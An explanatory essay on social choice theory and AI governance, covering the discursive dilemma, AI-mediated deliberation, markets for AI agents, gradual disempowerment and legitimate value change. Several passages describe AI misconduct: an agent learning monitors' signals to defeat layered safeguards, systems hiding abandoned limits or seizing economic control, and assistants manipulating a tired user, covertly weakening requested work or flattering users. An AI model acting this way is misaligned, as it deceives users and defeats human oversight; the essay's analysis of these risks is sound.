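Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for a valid dismissal, and a different majority denies that the dismissal is valid. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised it in 2002. Suppose two or more people judge a set of propositions that includes two logically independent ones, the claim that both are true, and the denials of all three. Each person's judgements are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them. List and Pettit proved that no rule can turn every possible combination of such judgements into group judgements that meet the same standards if the rule must also treat everyone alike and decide every proposition in the same way, based only on what the members think of that proposition.

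The three judges show why. Two of them think Tom hid the mistake, two think the hearing was fair, and two deny that both are true. A rule that treats all judges and all propositions alike can only count supporters, and each claim has two, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it also contradicts itself, because it holds that Tom did not hide the mistake and the hearing was unfair, but also that he did hide it and the hearing was fair.

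This is a serious problem for the proposal, because a natural design would have each limited system follow people's wishes on its own question. One majority may want better public services, another lower taxes, and another no new borrowing. Three systems could each do what most people asked and together produce a budget that can't be carried out.

### Ways out of the theorems

Arrow's theorem considers only how people rank the options, so one way to avoid its conclusion is to ask how much they care. Suppose we could measure how good each option would be for each person on a common scale.

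| | More nurses | A new scanner | Longer opening hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Maya | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Tom | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 17 | 14 | 16 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 2 | 4 |

There is no longer a cycle, but the best choice still depends on what the group wants. Hiring nurses gives the highest total, while opening for longer gives the best result for whoever ends up worst off. Richer information lets the group avoid an arbitrary result only after it has chosen a moral principle. It is also hard to know whether Dana's 10 means the same as Tom's, and people have a reason to exaggerate if their scores affect the outcome.

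A second solution is to restrict the questions. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting doesn't produce cycles if the options lie along a line, such as budgets from small to large, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every alternative. Limited systems might do well with questions like this. The judges could restrict their questions by voting only on the two conditions and deducing the verdict, or by voting only on the verdict. Both methods are consistent, but Tom loses under the first and wins under the second.

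The group could also accept incomplete preferences and rank X above Y only when everyone agrees. This never produces a cycle, and a group with gaps in its ranking, like a person with gaps, needn't waste money. However, the rule doesn't help the group choose when people disagree. If the hospital then carries on as before, the rule favours whoever likes things as they are.

The theorems mean that no rule for collective choice is so neutral that people can avoid deciding what matters. Collective choice is still possible, though, and the theorems don't show that all rules are equally bad.

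### Agreeing on a statement

Arrow's theorem assumes a fixed set of options, but people who disagree can look for a new one. Dana, Maya and Tom might all be happy to hire two nurses for the evenings, even if they never agree on how to rank the original three options.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues tested whether a language model could help small British groups find this kind of agreement on divisive issues such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each participant wrote an opinion. One model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how much each participant would like them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that the participants then ranked the four most promising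 drafts. They also wrote critiques, which the system used to revise the statement.

Tessler and colleagues report that the 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements, a modest lead. Groups were less divided after the AI mediated, but not after members only shared their opinions.

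According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), revised statements won more approval even after allowing for the extra time and effort people put in. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but revision gave minorities more than their share. That might protect people whom a vote would ignore, or it might be unfair to everyone else.

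This is good early evidence that people can agree on something without first agreeing on how to rank everything. But endorsing a statement is much easier than living with a decision. Maximizing approval also favors statements like "everyone deserves good care" that leave out who will pay for it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that few researchers have tested how well language models do this kind of work.

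Critics also question the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's (2025) objection that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the system's target, training data and aggregation method each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the results but argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democracy depends. If Dana and Maya each talk only to a machine, they may reach agreement without learning to get along.

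Other methods don't look for one statement. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Pol.is, which groups people by how they vote on each other's views and shows them where they disagree. Another method produces several statements that represent different parts of a group in proportion to their size. These methods put less pressure on people to agree, but someone still has to decide.

Some projects have also tried to use AI in public consultation. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, interviewed some of the teams and concluded that they shared several largely unspoken assumptions. The paper suggests that other forms of participation may have to come from outside the technology industry.

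Deliberation is also hard to scale because people have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. *Habermolt* therefore proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save much of that time, but each representative would have to represent its person's preferences accurately, and models' estimates of people's preferences have so far contradicted each other. People might also lose the chance to change their own minds, which is a large part of why deliberation is worthwhile.

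### When self-interest serves other people

Markets let people benefit each other without agreeing on anything except a price. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of a cup of coffee, which depends on farmers, scientists, drivers and baristas who mostly work for their own benefit. The drinker gets what she wants because she has money, which she earns mainly by doing work that other people want.

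Economists have proved a general version of this. If nobody is powerful enough to set prices, everyone knows what they are buying, and every effect on other people has a price, then a market in equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, meaning that any change that helped one person would hurt another. This is impressive because the result doesn't depend on building a theory of the good life into the market. But real markets often don't meet these conditions, and Pareto optimality is a narrow standard of success.

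One condition fails when trade harms third parties. Suppose a factory and its customer gain £10 between them from a batch of plastic, while the smoke does £15 of harm to the neighbours. The sale will go ahead, even though it leaves everyone £5 worse off in total. A tax equal to the harm, called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, would prevent this sale but still allow one that gained the factory and customer £20.

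*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes such taxes for AI agents. For example, agents that fill a shared database with repetitive text make it slower and less accurate for all the others. An agent would pay a high fee for submitting text that was 95% redundant and a low fee for new, verifiable information. But the paper acknowledges that repetition is sometimes useful, so someone would have to judge how harmful it was before setting the fee.

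Unequal purchasing power is a problem even when every condition holds. In the market for Saturday shifts, suppose Dana wants the day off for a concert, while the colleague who would pay only £40 has a sick child and no savings. Dana gets the day off and the market scores 100% for efficiency, because the score measures how much people would pay, not how much they need the day. The random traders' near-perfect scores measured efficiency in the same way.

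Markets also give people what they will pay for, which may not be good for them. A group of simple AI systems competing to sell online gambling, for example, could become very good at it. Markets can still improve wellbeing, but only when other rules limit harm, share out purchasing power and protect people from some of their own choices.

### Whether competition produces values

Those rules need someone to enforce them. In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge considered what might happen without an enforcer in a world where trillions of AI systems compete. The usual fear, which he takes from Scott Alexander, is that competition would remove every value that doesn't help its holder survive. A system that used some of its resources for kindness would lose to one that used them all for growth.

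Millidge replies that evolution was just as harsh and still produced creatures that love their friends. A group that cooperates can beat individuals who don't, if it can deal with cheats. He thinks this is why people developed affection, anger at those who break agreements, and eventually ideas such as honour and justice. In his view, these values are rules of thumb for cooperation. With a rule like "Don't steal", people don't have to calculate each time whether theft would benefit them.

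He lists six conditions under which competition tends to produce such values, and he is open about how AI systems might not meet them.

| Condition | What might happen with AI systems |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | One system might become stronger than all the others combined |
| Both sides can gain from a deal | Systems that each want only one thing might have little to trade |
| Cheating is possible, and others can punish it | Systems might read each other's thoughts, so that nobody could cheat and values that restrain cheating would disappear |
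| Memory and reputation | Systems would probably remember more than people do |
| Good communication | Systems could probably communicate much faster than people |
| Limited computing power | Systems might calculate exactly when cheating pays, and so need no rules of thumb |

Like one of Kant's devils, even the strongest system would have to cooperate as long as the others could unite to defeat it. But Millidge also thinks AI systems might merge, which could turn a world of many minds back into a world with one. Ancient empires stayed limited in size partly because a general sent to conquer new land might rebel, but an AI could send a copy of itself instead.

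Some readers doubted that these would be human values even if every condition held. One distinguished caring about a friend from having learned that friendly behaviour is useful. As a child, this reader had a habit of asking their parents for lifts, and dropped it as soon as it stopped being useful. An AI might drop cooperation just as easily. Another reader pointed out that AI systems could have trust, reputation and coalitions among themselves and leave people out, just as people cooperate with each other on a huge scale without much benefit to chickens. Someone defending the talk accepted that cooperation needn't include humans.

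Millidge suggests that people could align different AI systems with different but overlapping values, so that most would oppose anything terrible. There is a little evidence that variety helps. In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had communities of language-model agents talk to each other and write constitutions. Communities with more diverse values kept their values more stable and produced more creative principles. But nobody had to live under the constitutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have been good for people.

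Millidge argues convincingly that competition needn't destroy all cooperation. His argument is much less reassuring for people, because under his conditions systems cooperate with those who have something to offer or can punish a cheat. People's wellbeing would then depend on whether the AI systems still needed them.

### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence is already much of the reason institutions serve people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who will carry out orders. People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. If AI systems took over most of the work people now do, both kinds of influence would weaken.

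A purely selfish government shows how this could happen. Suppose a policy would earn it £5 billion but reduce people's wages, and so its revenue from taxing them, by 10%. If that tax brings in £100 billion, the policy would cost the government £10 billion, so it protects people's wages out of self-interest. If the tax brings in £20 billion and AI companies fund the rest of the budget, the policy would cost only £2 billion, so the government goes ahead. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which often depend less on their citizens and give less weight to what they want.

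The loss could be hard to notice because people might grow richer for years while their share of economic power shrank. Later, AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, and even necessities could become unaffordable. Paying everyone an income from the profits of AI would help, but people would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them.

This directly challenges the proposal, because it requires no superior mind and no plot. Each limited system could do its job exactly as asked, and companies would use these systems because their rivals did. The overall result would be one that nobody chose, emergent like the path across the lawn.

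The argument may overstate how much people's influence depends on their usefulness. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, and many countries look after retired people, who no longer work but still vote. But elections depend on officials, police and soldiers who respect the result, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over some of their work too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. If the disruption itself slowed that progress, people would have more time to respond. Even so, anyone who relies on a collective to improve wellbeing has to explain why it would keep serving people once it no longer needed them.

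### Rules for many AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* offers one of the most detailed plans for governing such a collective, with four layers of protection. The first is a set of market rules, such as the tax on repetitive text, deposits that agents lose if they cause harm, and automatic halts when activity surges. The other three are minimum standards for each agent, constant monitoring by people and machines, and outside institutions such as courts and insurers.

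The layers would protect people well only if they failed for different reasons. If each layer missed one dangerous event in ten, all four would miss only one in 10,000 if their misses were independent, but one in ten if the same trick fooled every layer. Large juries fail to meet this assumption of independence, and an agent that learned what the monitors looked for might deliberately make the layers fail together. The paper therefore suggests keeping some of the warning signs secret.

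The paper identifies other ways the rules could fail. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating, by watching what the others charge. Safety can also put agents at a competitive disadvantage. If careful agents cost £1.10 per task and careless ones cost £1, buyers who can't tell them apart will choose the careless ones. Certificates would let careful agents charge more, as long as buyers cared about safety and the checks didn't cost too much. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) treats this as an unsolved problem and calls for certification that doesn't penalise the agents that comply.

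Some central body would also have to run the register of agents, the halts and the penalties. If powerful people or a group of AI agents captured that body, they could turn off the protections or use them against everyone else. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges this danger and notes that many of its proposed measures don't exist yet. Its aim is also narrower than wellbeing, so a market with all these protections could still give the free Saturday to Dana instead of the parent of the sick child.

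### Local stewards and stronger rivals

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, favours building from the bottom up. She explained her plan in an October 2025 conversation with plex, who works on AI safety. People would first practise by improving today's technology, such as the algorithms that recommend videos and posts. They would use the improved systems to cooperate better, and then build many local AI stewards, which Tang calls Kamis. Each Kami would care only about its own community and act like a coach, helping people work together without taking orders from any one of them.

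Tang thinks this makes the problem of values much easier. A village or a hospital can often work out what is right for itself, even though working out what is right for everyone may be hopeless. Communities would take only the conflicts they couldn't resolve themselves to the next level up, a principle known as subsidiarity. This fits what the theorems allow, since it leaves many comparisons unmade and keeps most agendas small. But as plex points out, every local decision can look good while the whole system moves towards something terrible. The three budget programs have the same weakness.

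The main objection is that stewards with limits might lose to systems without them. Suppose a steward's resources grow by 8% each period because it spends some of its income on people, while the resources of a rival that spends nothing on them grow by 10%. If they start equal, the rival has about 99% of their combined resources after 250 periods. The steward is also far richer than when it started, so this is a disaster only if the two compete for something scarce, such as land, or if the rival attacks, both of which seem quite likely.

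A small penalty would remove the rival's advantage. If the other systems took 2% of its resources every period, it would grow more slowly than the steward. But if they caught it only once in ten periods, they would have to take about 17% each time. The argument therefore depends heavily on detection. In the conversation, plex argues that it is much easier to hide how far a system has abandoned its limits than to detect it, and that companies will make more money from systems with fewer limits.

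Tang answers with the example of Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Companies stopped making it after governments agreed to phase it out, and she stresses that good replacements weren't yet available on a large scale at the time of the agreement. She thinks people could come to see unlimited AI as similarly irresponsible, especially since most useful AI products already have to be steerable. But plex finds the comparison too weak, because replacing Freon was fairly cheap and no country has given up a technology as valuable as advanced AI. Tang's example shows that people can sometimes overcome competitive pressure, but not that they could stop a rival that was already more capable than they were.

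They agree on more than this suggests. Both want a stable overarching agreement that prevents the worst outcomes and otherwise leaves communities free, and both would consider it a success if humanity could coordinate well enough to recognize that the next step was too dangerous and not take it. But whoever enforced the agreement would need enough power to stop the strongest AI system, and that power would make the enforcer worth capturing. People would still have to give the enforcer some values, but the list could be short, because far more people can agree that no system should seize control of everyone else than can agree on how everyone should live.

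## Changing people to fit AI

Rules like these restrain AI systems without changing people's values. HTEC criticizes people for thinking only about aligning superintelligence with themselves and never about "aligning ourselves with it", but doesn't explain what that would involve. It could mean that people learn to use AI well and to question it, that institutions such as hospitals and courts change how they work, or that people's values move towards those that an AI holds or recommends.

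### Skills, institutions and values

Learning is the easiest change to accept, because people can do it without changing what they care about. If Dana knows that her assistant tends to agree with her, she can ask it for the best argument against her plan, which will help her pursue the values she already has. She may lose some skills. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of navigating by the stars, which people can safely forget once they have GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those judgements.

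The case for changing institutions is that individuals can't check everything. Dana can't inspect the program that ranks applicants for the laboratory post, but the hospital can refuse to buy a program that nobody has audited.

A much stranger change to institutions would be to let people make contracts with AI systems, as MacAskill proposed in an interview with Rob Wiblin in February 2026. Suppose an AI with bad goals has a 50% chance of seizing the world economy, worth about $1 quadrillion. If it values every dollar equally, it would prefer a deal only if offered more than $500 trillion. An AI that preferred a safe, modest payment to a gamble would accept less, and MacAskill thinks much the same preference explains why people in rich democracies seldom rebel. But an AI can't sue someone who breaks a promise, and it may suspect that the offer is a test, so the plan needs institutions that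 an AI would have reason to trust.

The best argument for changing people's values comes from Price and Vold, who observe that humans are "far from reliably human-friendly". People do terrible things to each other and to animals, and they easily ignore the suffering of strangers. A powerful AI that shared these habits would make them more dangerous. If an AI could find better values, people would have the same reason to learn from it as from a human reformer. They might lose some freedom to behave badly, but Price and Vold point out that people have also lost the freedom to keep slaves and to send children to work in factories.

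This shows that human values could be better, but not that any particular AI has better ones. GPT-4o's choices implied that some nationalities' lives were worth several times more than others'. Price and Vold recognise that someone has to tell the machine what to look for, but people are confused about their own ideals.

### Two programmes for mutual adaptation

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) focus mostly on skills and institutions in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They reviewed more than 400 papers, most published between 2019 and January 2024, and later reworked the review as a position paper. Besides the usual work of fitting AI to people, they want people to learn roughly how AI systems work, ask the systems to justify their answers step by step, and trust each system as far as its record deserves. Groups would check outputs together, and institutions would audit and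 regulate the systems.

Shen and colleagues found large gaps in the research on how people adapt to AI. Many studies tried to explain particular AI decisions, but few taught people general skills for using and criticising AI. Most also assumed that the AI was an assistant less capable than its user. That assumption no longer holds in some fields, and people find it much harder to check work they couldn't have done themselves.

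They also suggest forecasting how people's values may change, so that AI systems can adapt in advance. But a forecast could cause the change it predicts. If an assistant predicts that Dana will soon care less about privacy and starts sharing her records more freely, she may get used to it and come to care less as a result.

In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask people to change their values too. They see no reason why a superintelligence would keep to conventional human values, and they expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. Humans would then need to develop new values together with it. Under the principles they propose, people would show empathy, respect the privacy of AI systems and adapt their laws, while AI systems would be altruistic, keep people safe and accept constraints. Both would respect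 each other's autonomy and build mutual trust.

To get there, Zeng and colleagues would try to give AI a sense of self and real empathy while people can still control it. Humans would keep the final decision, with help from automated checks for mismatches between the AI's values and theirs. These checks would also correct people's biases, which is in some tension with giving people the final decision, since they could reject any correction. If they couldn't, someone else would have to decide which of their values are biases.

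Zeng and colleagues call their principles a very initial design and admit that nothing guarantees harmony. Harmony is also a poor measure of success. A prisoner who comes to share his guard's outlook gets on better with the guard, but few people would say his values had improved.

### How AI already moves people's judgements

AI systems can start changing people without anyone's permission. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how far AI can shift opinions, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unpolitical. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people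 than the unpolitical chats did.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for pay and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they improved so little that it could have been chance.

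The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

The false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as the true ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). This weakens the hope that people can protect themselves just by learning to be critical. However well Dana has learned to question AI, she can't check 37 claims in 15 minutes.

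The effects had mostly worn off when the researchers contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but many people talk to an AI every day. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21p and professional canvassers by about 7p, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

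People can also change their minds about a policy without changing their values, so these experiments are weaker evidence that AI can change people's values.

#### Feedback between people and AI

AI can also change people's judgements without trying to persuade them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in which interacting with AI strengthened people's biases significantly more than interacting with other people did. The paper gives two reasons: AI systems tend to amplify the biases they learn, and people see AI differently from how they see each other.

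For example, suppose half the slides of a certain unclear type actually show disease, but Dana's colleagues call 55% of them diseased. An AI that learns to give their most common answer may call all of them diseased. If the colleagues then follow the AI on half the slides and use their own judgement on the rest, they will call 77.5% diseased. If developers train the next AI on those answers, the mistake will look even more like common knowledge.

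Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out when such a loop would run out of control. In their model, many users and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each user gathers some evidence, reads the AI's estimate and updates their own. The AI reads all the users' estimates and updates its own. The users treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice.

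Let *n* be the number of users, *a* the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and *b* the weight each user gives the AI's belief. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Suppose the AI has one unit of unjustified confidence. Each user picks up *b* units, and the AI reads back *ab* from each of them, so the original unit comes back as

*n* × *a* × *b*

With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, this value is 0.81, and the error fades. With both weights at 0.11, it is 1.21, and the error grows with each round. New evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the growing error eventually outweighs it. Qiu and colleagues prove that when the value is above 1, the group has no chance of settling on the right answer, even though everyone becomes increasingly certain.

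The low threshold may be less alarming than it looks for a chatbot with millions of users. Qiu and colleagues point out that people probably give less weight to each voice as a crowd grows. People can also check facts and notice that the AI is repeating their own views. The model concerns a number with a correct value, however. If some moral questions have no correct answer, the danger is that a loop would remove the alternatives before people had considered them.

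Qiu and colleagues then had 100 copies of a small language model play people with opinions on a topic. Each consulted an "expert" that was another copy summarising the group's views. On all four topics, opinions gathered near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the copies how much to trust the expert, so the result shows how such a feedback loop could work more than how people behave.

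The evidence from real users is mixed. Over a year of conversations with ChatGPT models on a third-party website, the ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages became less varied among GPT-4 users and more varied among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. On the main measure of diversity, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. People may also have changed what they used the chatbot for. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

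#### Handing over the judgement

Some users ask AI to make value judgements for them. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it in one week of December 2025. They looked for three risks: that the AI would distort users' picture of reality, that users would leave moral judgements to it, and that users would let it make decisions that should express their own values.

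Severe cases of each were rare, occurring in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development. People asked whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulating them and whether they should leave. Claude sometimes gave a firm verdict, and users seldom argued. Some users sent messages Claude had written and later regretted sending them, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

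Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a user adopting a moral judgement that went against their own values. This is weak reassurance, because they could detect such a case only if the user said so in the same conversation. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave more approval than average to those with at least a moderate risk. A company that trains its AI to please people in the short term could therefore unintentionally encourage them to hand over more of their judgement.

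### When a change of values is legitimate

Teachers, friends and books change everyone's values, so a change isn't wrong just because an AI caused it. Two cases help show what could make it wrong.

Maya distrusts technicians who trained abroad and checks their samples twice as often as anyone else's. Her assistant shows her that they make errors at the same rate as everyone else and asks how she would feel if colleagues treated her that way. They argue about it for several weeks, and she gives up the prejudice.

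Dana's AI assistant starts by choosing her shifts, and later chooses which friends she sees and which jobs she applies for. When she objects, it waits until she is tired and reminds her how much she dislikes making decisions. After a year she decides very little for herself and is perfectly content. Price and Vold worry about a future like this on a larger scale, in which AI guardians keep people in a "well-curated moral zoo" and manage it so well that nobody notices they are confined.

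The two cases differ partly in what each person was told. Maya learned facts that counted against her view. Everything Dana heard may also have been true, since making decisions can be tiring, but the assistant never mentioned what she was giving up. For a change to be fair, then, what the person hears must be true and must include the main reasons against changing. This is hard to ensure, because Maya can't tell from the conversation alone whether the error rates are real. She depends on the hospital to publish them, so whether a person's change of mind is legitimate can depend on a public institution.

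Manipulation is harder to define. One rough test is whether the influence would still work, and whether the person would still accept it, if she knew what the AI was doing and why. Maya's assistant could tell her openly that it thought she was being unfair, but Dana's could hardly admit that it was waiting until she was too tired to resist. The test also rules out some ways of getting good results. If Maya's assistant had invented a heroic surgeon who trained abroad, she might have lost her prejudice just as completely, but the same kind of trick could equally have given her a new one.

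It also matters whether the person can go back. Maya still has colleagues who disagree with her, and nothing prevents her from reconsidering. Dana has lost touch with her friends and let good jobs pass, so she would find it hard to live differently even if she wanted to. We can't require every change to be fully reversible, because people can't unlearn a fact or become who they were before they had children. But they can keep the means to reconsider and to act on a new decision. We may need to protect those means for whole societies as well as individuals. If everyone used the same assistant, each person might be free to change back, but there might be nobody left to argue for doing so.

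#### Why later approval isn't enough

Both women approve of the change afterwards. Maya is ashamed of how she used to behave, and Dana says she has never been happier. If approval afterwards were enough, both changes would be legitimate.

But changing someone's values also changes how she judges the change. If a different assistant had made Dana so fond of independence that she quit the hospital and refused all advice, she would have approved of that too. Her later approval would therefore justify making her either dependent or independent, depending only on which assistant reached her first. The test would also favour the most thorough methods, because an assistant that removed all her doubts would pass, while one that left some might fail.

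Something like this already happens with beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed still held those beliefs and expressed no regret.

We can't rely only on Dana's earlier judgment either. She would have refused to become so dependent if asked in advance, but Maya might also have refused to let a machine lecture her about prejudice. If every change needed prior consent, people could keep their worst values forever. Approval is better evidence when the person had a real chance to withhold it. If Dana spent some months without the assistant, saw her old friends, heard the best case for making her own choices and still preferred her new life, her approval would be much stronger evidence.

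These conditions allow people to be content with less freedom. Dana might know exactly what she was giving up and still choose to enter a convent, or let a program pick her shifts because she would rather think about something else. Sharma and colleagues also accept that adults sometimes choose to defer to an authority. Dana's case is wrong because of how the assistant produced her contentment. A legitimate change also doesn't have to be an improvement, since a person who is well informed and free from manipulation could still decide to care less about strangers.

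### Whether AI should encourage better values

Even if an AI could improve people's values by fair means, trying to do so might not be its job. In his interview with Wiblin, MacAskill describes a range of possible designs, from an AI that obeys any instruction, harmful or not, to one with goals entirely its own, which helps people only if they pay it or it happens to want to.

Existing systems are somewhere in between, since they refuse some requests. MacAskill would go a little further and give AI what he calls prosocial drives, so that it helps people consider how their actions affect others and reflect on what they value. He doesn't want it to promote a particular moral view. He has in mind nudges that people would welcome on reflection, or that clearly benefit society with little downside for the user.

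His main reason is the scale of AI's influence. He expects AI systems to do more and more of the world's work, including advising heads of state and helping ordinary people decide how to vote. Many people won't have strong views on a question and will happily follow an adviser they trust. The adviser's character will then affect the result, and a handful of companies currently decide that character.

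Wiblin objects that this same fact is a reason for AI not to share its moral opinions. Someone who shares the developers' values may like an assistant that tries to make her a better person, but someone with different values will wonder how it has altered its answers to manipulate her. Critics of moral enhancement raise a similar worry about whoever would run such a programme.

Sharma and colleagues object on different grounds. They think people have to discover their values for themselves, so developers shouldn't train AI to embody a fixed set of good ones. Even a benevolent AI may disempower a user if it replaces her judgement with its own. They want AI to help her work out what she cares about, which is close to part of MacAskill's proposal. The disagreement is sharpest when a user's values are bad even after she has thought about them.

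Suppose Maya, before she changes her mind, asks her assistant for an email arguing that the laboratory shouldn't hire a technician who trained abroad. An obedient assistant writes it. The kind MacAskill favours might first ask whether she has any evidence about this applicant. A more forceful one might refuse, or might secretly weaken the argument and let her think it had done its best. Secretly weakening the argument is the worst of these for Maya's autonomy, because she can't object to something she doesn't know about. Asking for evidence leaves the decision with her. But the applicant also has interests, and respecting Maya's autonomy doesn't oblige an assistant to help her treat someone else unfairly.

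An AI that did exactly as users asked wouldn't be neutral either, because people often want agreement, and agreement influences them too. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues showed that flattery from AI can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, and more likely to trust and depend on the AI. If Maya's assistant always tells her that she is right, it may strengthen her prejudice without stating a moral view. This is a good reason to prefer an assistant that openly raises other people's interests over one that only pleases its user.

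To address Wiblin's worry, MacAskill would limit AI to broad values that hardly anyone disputes. This would make it harder for a company to impose its own philosophy on everyone, but it would also limit how much people could learn. In 1700, few people in Britain publicly opposed the slave trade, and an adviser that kept to undisputed values would have said little against it. To help people correct mistakes that nearly everyone shares, AI would have to say things most people don't yet accept. It could do this openly, as one of several voices that disagree, and leave people free to ignore it.
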